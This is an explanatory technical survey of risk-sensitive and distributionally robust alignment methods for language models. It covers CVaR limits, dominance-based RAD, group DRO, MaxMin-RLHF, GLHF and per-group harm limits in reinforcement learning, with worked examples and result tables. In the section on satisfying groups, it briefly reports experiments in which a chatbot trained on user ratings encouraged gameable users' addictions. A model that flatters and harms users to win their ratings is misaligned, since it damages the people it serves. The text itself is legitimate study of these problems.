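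With enough of these ratings, the guarantee holds even if the automatic score is a poor guide to human opinion. But a poor guide requires a stricter cutoff, which means drawing more responses or refusing more often. If one response in five scores below the cutoff, the system needs five draws on average. Chen and colleagues found that the number of draws needed fell as the two sets of scores became more alike. However, their test used an existing toxicity model in place of human raters, and a version of that model retrained on biased data supplied the automatic scores. The guarantee covers only prompts from the same distribution as those used to collect the ratings.

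### Comparing whole distributions

First-order stochastic dominance compares a new model with a reference model at every level of cost. Suppose we sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, and let *Q*(*q*) be the cost at position *q* in the list, so that 10 percent of responses cost more than *Q*(0.9). These values are quantiles. The new model is safer in the sense of dominance if

*Q*_new(*q*) ≤ *Q*_ref(*q*) for every *q* between 0 and 1

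This demanding standard implies that the average and the CVaR of any tail are also no higher than before. But it leaves many pairs of models unranked, because each model causes less harm than the other in some part of the list.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore train on a substitute. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), maximises reward on condition that

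average over *q* of max(*Q*_ref(*q*) − *Q*_new(*q*), 0) ≥ κ

The left side adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new model is safer and counts the others as zero. Counting the others as zero lets part of the distribution get worse without reducing the total, whereas the similar step in RePO makes the limit stricter.

For example, suppose every response from the reference model costs 0. The new model's cost is −12 for nine tenths of responses and +50 for the rest. The gaps average 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets the RAD condition at κ = 10, the value Chittepu and colleagues used. But the worst tenth of responses has become much more harmful. The average cost is −5.8, so this model would fail the average limit of −10 that they set for Safe RLHF. As written, the RAD condition is looser than a limit on the average, because any model that lowers the average by κ meets it, but not every model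 that meets it lowers the average by κ.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "does not by itself certify" dominance. They show that

fall in average cost = gaps where the new model is safer − gaps where it is more harmful

so the condition guarantees an improvement of κ only if the second set of gaps disappears. They write that these gaps usually approach zero as training proceeds. The main results report the difference between the two sets, which doesn't show whether the second one reached zero.

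Training also requires calculating how the gaps change when the model changes slightly. For this, RAD uses optimal transport, which finds the plan for turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Moving probability from a new-model cost *x* to a reference cost *y* has a penalty of *y* − *x* if *y* is higher and zero otherwise. The smallest total penalty equals the average gap. RAD adds a small term that favours more spread-out plans, which makes the result vary smoothly with the model's costs so that training can follow its slope.

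RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. If the weights never fall as harm rises, the weighted average of the quantiles is a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and spreading all the weight evenly over the worst 10 percent gives CVaR. Linear and power weights are in between. The worst 1 percent of responses gets 1 percent of the weight in the ordinary average, about 2 percent with linear weights and 10 percent with CVaR.

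Chittepu and colleagues trained seven versions of RAD from Qwen2.5-3B, and the table shows six of them. The cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe. For HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's responses with those of Safe RLHF.

| Training | Safe responses | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
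| Before safety training | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so its advantage seems to come from emphasising the tail rather than from comparing whole distributions. The CVaR version gave safe responses most often, but its lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between three training runs. The leads with power and exponential weights are more convincing. RAD and Safe RLHF also used different training algorithms, which may explain some of the difference.

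### Whose worst outcomes?

Policies A to D each cause 100 expected harms a year among one million users. Under each policy, a randomly chosen user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmed in a randomly chosen year. The pooled outcomes therefore have the same distribution, so no measure of that distribution can distinguish the four policies. This applies to the average, chance constraints, CVaR, every spectral risk measure and stochastic dominance.

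CVaR adds particularly little when harm either happens or doesn't. If the average harm rate is *m* and the tail is the worst fraction *a* of outcomes, then

CVaR = *m*/*a* if *a* is at least *m*, and 1 if *a* is smaller

In the first case, the tail contains all the harm, so CVaR is the average harm *m* divided by the tail's size *a*. With *m* at 1 in 10,000 and *a* at 1 percent, CVaR is 1 in 100 for all four policies. Limiting CVaR to *b* is then the same as limiting the average to *a* × *b*. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends CVaR to distributions with such jumps, which are common in practice.

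CVaR also equals a rescaled average when harms differ in severity, provided that costs are never negative and the fraction of outcomes with any harm is no larger than the tail. The two differ mainly when harm is more common than that, or when harmless responses have negative costs, as in Safe RLHF.

A CVaR limit does cap the average risk of any subgroup that accounts for at least a fraction *a* of outcomes, because no such group can be worse off than the worst fraction *a*. A smaller group could face a higher risk. In policy B, the exposed users are 1 percent of the total and their risk is 1 in 100, so they reach the cap. A limit strict enough to rule out B would also rule out A, where everyone's risk is 1 in 10,000. In the yes-or-no case, the average already implies the same cap, as in the earlier calculation for groups above a certain size.

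The four policies look quite different if CVaR measures something other than pooled outcomes. It can be calculated from a list of every user's individual risk, or from the total number of people harmed in each year:

| Policy | Pooled outcomes, worst 1% | Individual risk, worst 1% of users | Individual risk, worst 0.01% of users | People harmed, worst 1 in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 135 |
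| B | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 135 |
| C | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| D | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Certain harm | 100 |

CVaR of individual risk is higher for B and D, which concentrate harm on particular people. B and D score the same if the tail is 1 percent of users, because D's 100 certain victims are then averaged with 9,900 people who face no risk. Their scores differ if the tail is 0.01 percent. But B doesn't stand out on this measure if nobody can tell which users are exposed.

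CVaR of the yearly total is highest for C, where one event can harm 100,000 people. D ranks best of the four because its total never varies, even though it is certain to harm 100 people. A developer who adopted this limit would be acting on a moral view, an aversion to catastrophe, and would not protect the people at greatest risk in B and D.

A chance constraint on the total might not rule out C. If the developer required that, in at least 99 years out of 100, no more than 1,000 people be harmed, C would pass because its event happens in only one year in 1,000. Since C's past totals would probably show no harm, the developer would have to identify events that could affect many users at once, such as a faulty software update, and estimate their probability.

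The choice of unit can reverse which model a tail measure favours. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates CVaR over the responses to each prompt, then averages over all prompts. Suppose there are ten equally common prompts, and each harmful response has a harm score of 1 and every other response a score of 0. One model always gives a harmful response to one prompt and never to the others. A second model gives a harmful response to every prompt 10 percent of the time. Both models have an average score of 0.1, and the worst 10 percent of their pooled responses all score 1.

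When the tail is measured separately for each prompt, the first model scores 1 on one prompt and 0 on the other nine, for an average of 0.1. The second scores 1 on every prompt, because the worst 10 percent of responses to each are all harmful. The model that concentrates harm on one prompt therefore gets the better score. The measure accounts for unlucky responses to a given prompt, but averages over the differences between prompts. If only people with a rare disease send the harmful prompt, the model with the better score is the worse one for them.

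A limit that no response may break would avoid these choices because it applies no matter who receives the response. If any harm counts as a violation, the limit rules out all four policies. But it can't determine how to distribute the harm that remains when a system fails to stay within it.

### What tail limits cost

The first difficulty is the amount of data required. If a developer estimates CVaR for the worst 1 percent of responses by sampling and discarding the rest, it throws away 99 of every 100 responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) calls this inefficiency a central challenge. For the worst 1 in 10,000 responses, the developer would need to sample a million to get 100 examples.

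Researchers therefore tend to use much larger tails. RAD's CVaR version uses the worst 10 percent, so the worst 1 in 10,000 responses make up only a thousandth of its tail. The method can improve that tail considerably while barely changing the rarest and most serious failures.

Limiting the worst responses can also reduce helpfulness and increase average harm. Safe RLHF's responses scored higher on the reward model than RAD's more often than not when RAD used CVaR, linear weights or a single quantile, though not with the other weightings. The CVaR version's responses were also rated more harmful on average than Safe RLHF's, even though its worst responses were less harmful.

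Training on only the worst responses can lower a model's average performance, but how much depends on the task. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, small language models learned to complete film reviews positively. A model trained on the worst 10 percent of responses scored 0.66 on the worst 20 percent, while a model trained on the worst 90 percent scored 0.29. On the worst 80 percent, which is closer to an overall average, the first model scored 0.79 and the second 0.89. The results varied a lot between training runs. On a test of harmful responses, the model trained on the worst 10 percent did better on both measures, but that test did not measure helpfulness.

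Liu and colleagues know of no accepted procedure for choosing the size of the tail. Studies in the energy industry, for example, often try values from 10 percent down to 1 percent. Liu and colleagues trained one model that lets users choose the tail size each time they use it, so no one has to train a separate model for each setting. Someone could also use this control to choose a less cautious setting, so they recommend that developers restrict the range in fields such as medicine.

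All these methods also rely on a score to identify the worst responses. A tail limit concentrates training on the responses with the highest scores, including harmless ones that the cost model scored too high, such as the refusal that Pandit and colleagues described. It misses dangerous responses with low scores. If the cost model gives low scores to bad advice for people with a rare disease, a stricter tail limit gives those patients no extra protection.

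## Optimising for the worst-off population

Tail limits look for the worst outcomes, whoever they happen to. A developer can instead look for the population that a system serves worst, and train the system to do better for that population. In machine learning, the loss is a score for how badly a model does on an example, and ordinary training minimises the average loss. A distributionally robust objective considers a set *S* of populations and chooses the model that

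minimises the largest value of E_*Q*[loss] over all populations *Q* in *S*

where E_*Q* is the average over population *Q*. If *S* contains only the actual population, this is ordinary training. Adding populations to *S* makes the objective more cautious.

### Which populations to include

The simplest set of populations consists of groups that the developer names in advance, together with every mixture of them. A mixture's average loss can't be higher than the average in its worst group, so the objective reduces to minimising the highest average loss in any group. This method is known as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) applied it to neural networks.

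Another set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. With total variation distance, a limit of 0.1 lets up to 10 percent of the probability move from some examples to others. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the proportional change in each probability, so it only allows existing examples to become more or less common. Wasserstein distance also counts how far each example moves, so it can include prompts slightly different from any in the data. None of these populations has to match a real group of people. Sagawa and colleagues warn that such sets can include implausible populations and make a model too pessimistic.

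A developer can also include every subpopulation above a given size, whoever its members are. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) develops this approach for cases where nobody has recorded the relevant groups. American lenders, for example, generally can't ask loan applicants about their race.

### From subpopulations to CVaR

Protecting every subpopulation above a given size turns out to be the same as minimising CVaR, the average of the worst fraction of a distribution. Suppose that a subpopulation *Q* makes up a fraction *a* of the whole population *P*. It can't contain more people of any kind than the whole population does, so for every context *x*

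*a* × *Q*(*x*) ≤ *P*(*x*), which means *Q*(*x*) ≤ *P*(*x*)/*a*

If *a* is 1 percent, no context can count for more than 100 times its normal share. The subpopulation with the highest average loss is filled from the context with the highest expected loss, then the next highest, and so on until it reaches the fraction *a*. Its average loss is the average of the worst fraction *a* of expected losses, which is their CVaR. A larger subpopulation would have to include people with lower expected losses, so its average can't be higher.

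The choice of *a* determines how far the model moves from the average. Suppose a system must use one setting for everyone. The ideal setting is 0 for 90 percent of people and 10 for the rest, and each person's loss is the square of the distance between the setting used and their ideal.

| Smallest subpopulation protected | Best setting | Loss, large group | Loss, small group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
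| 100% (ordinary average) | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 64 | 10 |
| 20% or less | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) analyses similar examples. As the objective becomes more robust, its solution approaches the one that minimises the worst group's expected loss.

### Bad luck and vulnerability

This derivation applies CVaR to expected losses given the context, not to the losses that actually occurred. The difference matters when harm is partly random. Under policy A in the earlier example, everyone has the same 1 in 10,000 risk, and about 100 of a million users are harmed each year. If a developer calculates CVaR from outcomes, the worst-off 0.01 percent of users are those 100 people, who look like a group that was certain to be harmed even though they were no more vulnerable than anyone else.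 CVaR of expected harm given the context is 1 in 10,000, which correctly reflects that no group faces a higher risk.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, deliberately use outcomes instead of expected harm. They argue that safety depends on large errors being rare in the population as a whole, whatever their origin. That is a reasonable aim for a hospital that wants fewer disasters, but achieving it doesn't show whether the same patients are always at risk. CVaR of outcomes is never lower than CVaR of expected harm, so limiting it does protect vulnerable subpopulations, but it also makes the system more cautious wherever harm is random.

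*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) points out that expected harm is harder to measure than outcomes because nobody observes it directly. A developer can sample many of a language model's responses to the same prompt and count the harmful ones, but a person takes a piece of advice only once. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that people with similar characteristics face similar expected losses. In one version of their guarantee, the error shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −1/(*d* + 1), where *n* is the number of examples and *d* the number of characteristics. With 14 characteristics, halving the error would take about 33,000 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues suspect that this guarantee is too pessimistic, and their method did better in experiments than the guarantee predicts.

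The method also depends on what the context includes. If a vulnerable user's prompt looks like everyone else's, the expected harm given that prompt is an average over all the people who send it.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

Interest in these objectives grew between 2018 and 2020. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied services that developers repeatedly retrain on user data. If people who get poor results leave, their group supplies less data for the next round, and the service gets worse for the rest of the group. Hashimoto and colleagues minimised the worst-case loss across groups without knowing who belonged to which, an approach they based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice.

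When the groups are known, training usually reweights their losses. Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group, increase it when the group's loss is high, and train the model on the weighted losses. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapted this algorithm to language models.

Suppose that a large group supplies 90 percent of the training examples and a small group 10 percent. Both start with a weight of 0.5, and the step size for the weights is 0.1. One update in the version by Ramesh and colleagues then works as follows:

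1. The algorithm draws an example at random. Say it comes from the small group and has a loss of 0.8.
2. It divides the loss by the group's share of the data, which gives 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8.
3. It multiplies the small group's weight by exp(0.1 × 8), or about 2.23. The weight rises from 0.5 to 1.11.
4. It divides both weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. The small group now has a weight of 0.69 and the large group 0.31.
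5. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on this example, multiplying the size of the adjustment by 0.69 ÷ 0.1 = 6.9.

In ordinary training, the multiplier in the last step would be 1. If the example had come from the large group with a loss of 0.2, that group's weight would have risen only to 0.506, and the multiplier would have been 0.56.

Dividing by the group's share makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws from the small group, but it also makes each of those rare examples change the model a great deal.

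Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks where a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a small group. In one, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appeared in front of water, so a model could do well by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. The other two tasks were recognising hair colour, where blond men were rare, and judging whether two sentences contradict each other.

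| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, fixed weights | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The fixed weights gave every group equal influence regardless of its size. They worked fairly well on the images but not on the sentences, because a small group isn't necessarily the hardest one to learn.

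These gains depended on preventing the models from memorising their training data. With standard settings, the models that classified hair colour got almost every training example right, even in the worst group. Group DRO then had almost no loss left to reduce, and the worst group's accuracy on new images was 41.1 percent with both group DRO and ordinary training. Stopping training early raised it to 88.3 percent with group DRO but lowered it to 25.0 percent with ordinary training.

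### Language models and minority preferences

Standard RLHF trains a single reward model on everyone's judgments, which favours the majority when people disagree. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces minorities' disadvantage to the training objective itself and argues that developers should preserve differences in preferences when training the reward model.

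*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) sorts the preference data into groups and learns a separate reward model for each. It then trains the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. In a small test, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted short text, and the trained model produced text that was both. These preferences are compatible, so the test doesn't show what happens when satisfying one group means disappointing another.

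Ramesh and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They add the user's group to the prompt and minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. On survey data about global opinions, this improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences between groups. Including the group in the prompt lets the model answer people from different groups differently, which Sagawa and colleagues' models could not do.

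In 2025, researchers turned to objectives based on distance, which don't require group labels. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation distance to make both stages of RLHF robust. Its algorithm reweights each small batch of training examples. In a batch of ten with a distance of 0.1, it moves all the weight from the example with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, which then counts double. When models with 2 and 7 billion parameters were trained on one collection of preferences, the method improved average performance on other collections, especially for reasoning tasks.

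Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed robust versions of DPO based on Wasserstein distance and KL divergence. They trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on one set of preferences and tested them on others. The robust versions did better than ordinary DPO in these tests. Their guarantee is fairly weak, since halving the error in the model's parameters takes 16 times as much data. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, prove under similar simplifying assumptions that four times as much is enough. Their analysis covers the methods of Xu and colleagues as well as their own, which trains the model to match differences in reward between pairs of responses.

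*DARC* (2026) applies the idea when a model chooses an answer, without retraining it. The method favours responses with a high average score and little disagreement. Suppose everyone rates one response 8 out of 10, while 90 percent of people rate another 9.5 and the rest rate it 1. The second has the higher average, 8.65. But if the score is the average minus half the standard deviation, the second response gets 7.4 and the first still gets 8. This type of score equals the worst-case average over a set of distributions near the original one.

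Most of this work covers single responses. Extending some related methods to preferences over whole sequences of actions is still an open problem, according to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### A different policy for each group

Minimising the largest loss does not ensure that each group gets the best result available to it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore compare every group with its own best option. They study a model that chooses among a few fixed responses to one prompt. A lottery gives each response a probability, and a group's distortion is

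satisfaction under the best single lottery for the group ÷ satisfaction under the policy it actually gets

A distortion of 1 means the policy is as good for the group as the group's best lottery. A distortion of 1.28 means the group's best lottery would give it 28 percent more satisfaction than the policy does.

Distortion arises because comparisons show which response people prefer but not how strongly. Suppose 60 percent of a group slightly prefer response X, with satisfaction of 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y. The other 40 percent get 1 from Y and nothing from X. X wins most comparisons, but its average satisfaction is 0.36, compared with 0.70 for Y, so a policy that always gave X would have a distortion of 1.94.

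Brodkey and colleagues' method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a separate lottery for each group. A person who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of their lotteries, and each comparison they make updates all of those lotteries. This avoids learning a separate policy for every combination of groups, which can mean up to 2^*K* policies for *K* groups.

The first test of GLHF used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups: everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The learner received only one simulated comparison for each person in its training data. In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table shows the distortion of the worst group in each run, averaged over all runs.

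| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery for everyone, standard method | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| One lottery for everyone, learned with GLHF | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chance of every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Different lotteries for different groups, learned with GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee test, training for the whole population made the worst group worse off than choosing a coffee at random. Most of the improvement from 1.28 to 1.08 therefore undoes the damage from ignoring groups. The group-conditioned policy also did slightly better for the whole population.

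Brodkey and colleagues had already explored the coffee data and chose some groups because their preferences differed from the average, which favours a method that can tell groups apart. They did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership. The results also depend on the assumption that each extra rating point adds the same satisfaction for everyone.

The theoretical guarantee weakens as groups shrink. The policy's error for a group is the largest margin, wins minus losses, by which its members would on average prefer some other fixed lottery. With *T* comparisons and a group that makes up a share *p* of users, the bound on this error is roughly proportional to

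1 ÷ √(*T* × *p*)

because *T* × *p* is the number of people from the group that the data should contain. A group one hundredth the size has ten times the error, or needs a hundred times as many comparisons in total. In the coffee test, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 2.6 for people aged 45 and over. A margin can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for them. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 200,000 people from the group. If the group were 1 in 1,000 users, that would mean about 200 million people overall. The method may need far less data in practice, as the coffee results suggest, but the evidence for that comes from experiments and not from the theorem.

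### Satisfying a group and keeping it safe

None of these methods enforces a harm budget. They protect different populations, and what they improve is accuracy, reward or satisfaction:

| Method | Whom it protects | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The worst named group | Accuracy of predictions |
| Group robust preference optimisation | The worst named group | Fit to the group's preferences |
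| MaxMin-RLHF | The worst group found in the data | Reward |
| Robust RLHF | Populations with different prompts | Fit of the reward model, then reward |
| Robust DPO | Populations with different preferences | Fit to preferences |
| GLHF | Every named group, compared with its own best lottery | Satisfaction |

A group of users can be satisfied with a chatbot that is unsafe for them. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, gameable users gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their addictions. If those users rated a normal, careful chatbot poorly, a robust objective based on ratings would treat them as the worst-off group and give their ratings more weight. Training could then make the chatbot more harmful to the people the objective was meant to protect.

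A developer could use a harm score as the loss without changing the mathematics. But minimising harm alone would produce a system that refuses every request, so the objective must also include helpfulness. A budget also requires harm to stay below a set level, and minimising the worst group's harm doesn't ensure that. In their work on stochastic dominance, Chittepu and colleagues constrain a harm score, but they pool everyone's responses. Brodkey and colleagues describe a method by Latham and Moharrami (2026) that comes closer to a budget for groups because it guarantees protected groups a minimum level of welfare, but that level is still defined in terms of preferences rather than harm.

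### Objections and replies

Worst-case training can concentrate on mistakes in the data. If 1 percent of preference labels are wrong and the objective protects every subset of at least 1 percent, the worst subset may consist entirely of wrong labels, and training will focus on fitting them. Duchi and colleagues warn that an objective based on outcomes can just give more weight to every example the model gets wrong. Averaging within groups or over similar contexts reduces the problem, because random mistakes occur in all groups. It doesn't help if the mistakes are systematic, as when a cost model rates careful refusals as dangerous.

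Some methods make training less sensitive to wrong labels by discounting surprising ones. This can conflict with protecting minorities, because a surprising label may be the sincere choice of someone with unusual needs rather than an error. Asking the same person again, or checking whether similar people make the same choice, would help distinguish sincere choices from errors.

Minimising the largest loss can also leave other groups worse off than necessary when the worst group's loss can't be reduced. If one group's loss can't go below 0.6 while another's could be as low as 0.1, this objective does not reward bringing the second group below 0.6. Comparing each group with its own best result, as Brodkey and colleagues do, solves this, but the comparison can be misleading for harm. A group with a harm rate of 6 percent would look well treated if the lowest achievable rate were 5 percent, even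 though its members face a serious risk. A developer would need to consider both the absolute risk and how much of it better training could remove.

Protecting the worst-off group can also make the average worse, as Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, average accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, while the worst group's accuracy rose by 11 to 41. But in the bird test, the overall error rate rose from 3.0 to 6.5 percent, so if every error were equally harmful, expected harm would have more than doubled. Developers can compromise between the two objectives. In the earlier example, moving the setting from 1 to 2 reduces the small group's loss from 81 to 64 and raises the average only from 9 to 10.

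The conflict becomes smaller if the system can treat groups differently, as the coffee results show. A policy that adjusts to each person's group can often satisfy both groups, while a single setting must disappoint someone. The system then has to identify each person's group during use, which takes away some privacy.

Finally, the worst-off group may be one that nobody named. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO can still work when the named groups are only roughly right. Protecting all subpopulations above a given size also covers unnamed groups, but it can miss smaller ones. Suppose a system harms only users in a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 users, and harms half of them. The worst 1 percent of users then have an average risk of only 5 percent. Lowering the minimum size to 1 in 1,000 would reveal the group's true risk of 50 percent, provided that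 the recorded contexts distinguish its members from everyone else. But with so small a minimum, mislabelled cases could make up the entire worst subpopulation even if only one label in 1,000 is wrong.

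## Fairness constraints in reinforcement learning

Group DRO improves results for the worst-off group, but it doesn't keep any group's harm below a fixed level. A constrained Markov decision process can, if the developer replaces the single limit on average harm with a limit for each group. Researchers have also proposed requiring equal returns or equal harm rates across groups. A survey of this work, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the field as still at an early stage.

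### A separate limit for each group

Let *H*_g be the expected harm per person in group *g*, and *d*_g the limit for that group. The task is then to

maximise E[*R*] subject to *H*_g ≤ *d*_g for every group *g*

Each group has its own multiplier, which rises when harm in that group exceeds the group's limit, however safe the system is for everyone else. Safe answers can still offset harmful ones within a group, but not between groups.

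In the earlier two-group example, an average limit of 0.05 put all the harm in the small group and gave a reward of 0.10. Limiting each group to 0.05 lowers the reward to 0.055. The small group's harm rate drops from 0.5 to 0.05, while the large group's rises from zero to 0.05, because the optimisation uses all the harm the limits allow. In the version where reward rises with the square root of harm, the same limits would reduce the reward by only about 3.5 percent.

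A developer can also keep the overall limit of 0.05 and add a looser limit *c* for the small group. The reward is then 0.05 + 0.1*c*, which is 0.06 when *c* is 0.1 and 0.07 when *c* is 0.2.

Protecting subgroups takes more data. In a test on synthetic data, *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (2026) compares its own method, designed to protect subgroups, with one that enforces fairness only for the whole population. The subgroup method needed about 170 samples and the population-level method about 34, but the population-level method's fairness violations were more than 70 percent larger.

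### Equal returns, equal harm and social welfare

Parity rules limit the differences between groups. If *V*_g is the expected return for group *g*, meaning its total reward over time, the main rules are

return parity: |*V*_g − *V*_h| ≤ ε for every two groups *g* and *h*

harm parity: |*H*_g − *H*_h| ≤ ε for every two groups *g* and *h*

*Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) gives an early version of return parity, which requires the majority and the minority to have the same average cumulative reward. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) discounts later rewards and allows a small difference between the groups' returns. It shows that a gap in returns can come from differences in the groups' rewards, in how the system treats them, or in how often they reach each state. A system can therefore treat everyone in the same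 state alike and still produce unequal returns.

Return parity is useful only if the reward measures a benefit to the people in each group. If the reward measures a company's profit, equal returns mean the company earns the same from each group, whatever happens to the people in it.

Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, studied a system that chooses when to remind patients to collect their prescriptions. Women already collected theirs more often than men. When the researchers trained a policy on past records to maximise the average collection rate, the gap widened. Their method limits the gap, and the developer can set the limit to the gap under the old policy so that training doesn't widen it.

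Parity among 100 groups requires comparing 4,950 pairs, whereas setting a limit for each group would require only 100 constraints. Guo and colleagues suggest adjusting only the pair with the largest gap at each step.

A social welfare function instead combines the groups' returns into an objective to maximise. An earlier paper also called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes this approach for systems with several users. If *u*₁ is the lowest return, *u*₂ the next lowest and so on up to *u*_K, three common choices are

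generalised Gini: maximise *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*_K*u*_K, with larger weights on lower returns

Nash: maximise *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*_K, if all returns are positive

leximin: maximise *u*₁, then break ties by maximising *u*₂, and so on

They can favour different policies, as in this example with two groups of equal size:

| Policy | Return, group 1 | Return, group 2 | Average | Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | Nash | Lowest return |
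|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 2 | 6.5 | 5 | 22 | 2 |
| Y | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5.33 | 32 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The average favours X, Gini and Nash favour Y, and leximin favours Z. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) explains that such functions require a policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing. A policy that gave both groups 4 would be as equal as Z, but all three functions would rank it lower. None of them sets a maximum for harm, so if returns combine helpfulness and harm, very helpful answers can offset a high risk.

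### Levelling down

Parity can be achieved by making the worse-off group better off or the better-off group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the second approach levelling down when it is done solely to reduce a disparity and does not directly help anyone.

Suppose the lowest harm rate a system can achieve is 1 percent in a group with 90 percent of users and 4 percent in a group with the other 10 percent. Exact harm parity would force the system to raise the large group's rate to at least 4 percent. That would harm at least 27 more people per 1,000 users without making the small group any safer. A limit of 5 percent for each group would let the system keep both rates at their lowest.

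Limits on each group's harm can't be met by levelling down, because increasing one group's harm never helps another group meet its limit. If a policy meets every limit, so does any policy that is at least as safe for every group. Parity doesn't have this property, since making one group safer can widen the gap between groups.

The optimisation may still harm a better-off group to increase reward, as it did when group limits raised the large group's harm rate from zero to 0.05. A stricter overall budget would reduce this harm. Group limits also allow inequality below the limit. With a limit of 5 percent, one group could have a harm rate of 0.1 percent and another 4.9 percent. Lowering the limit narrows the possible gap without creating an incentive to level down.

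Levelling down can also happen during training. Guo and colleagues multiply the training signal from the better-off group by 1 − δ and the signal from the worse-off group by 1 + δ. The value of δ rises while the gap between the groups is too large. When δ is 0.4, the weights are 0.6 and 1.4, so the system still learns to help both groups. When δ is 1.2, the better-off group's weight is −0.2, so training lowers that group's reward. Guo and colleagues warn that this may be undesirable in practice. A developer could keep δ below 1, but the gap might then stay above the permitted size.

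*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Marrero, 2026) reports examples of both kinds of equality in a simulation of treatment for high blood pressure. Chen and Marrero divided patients into three groups by their risk of heart disease and stroke. Their method penalises differences in outcomes within each group and trains the treatment of worse-off patients to imitate that of the patient with the best expected outcome. They measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health.

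| High-risk group | Best-off patient | Median patient | Worst-off patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.78 | 18.64 | 17.06 |
| Penalty based on Wasserstein distance | 19.78 | 19.63 | 19.37 |
| KL version, penalty set to zero | 17.96 | 16.88 | 16.13 |
| KL version, strongest penalty | 13.62 | 13.53 | 13.37 |

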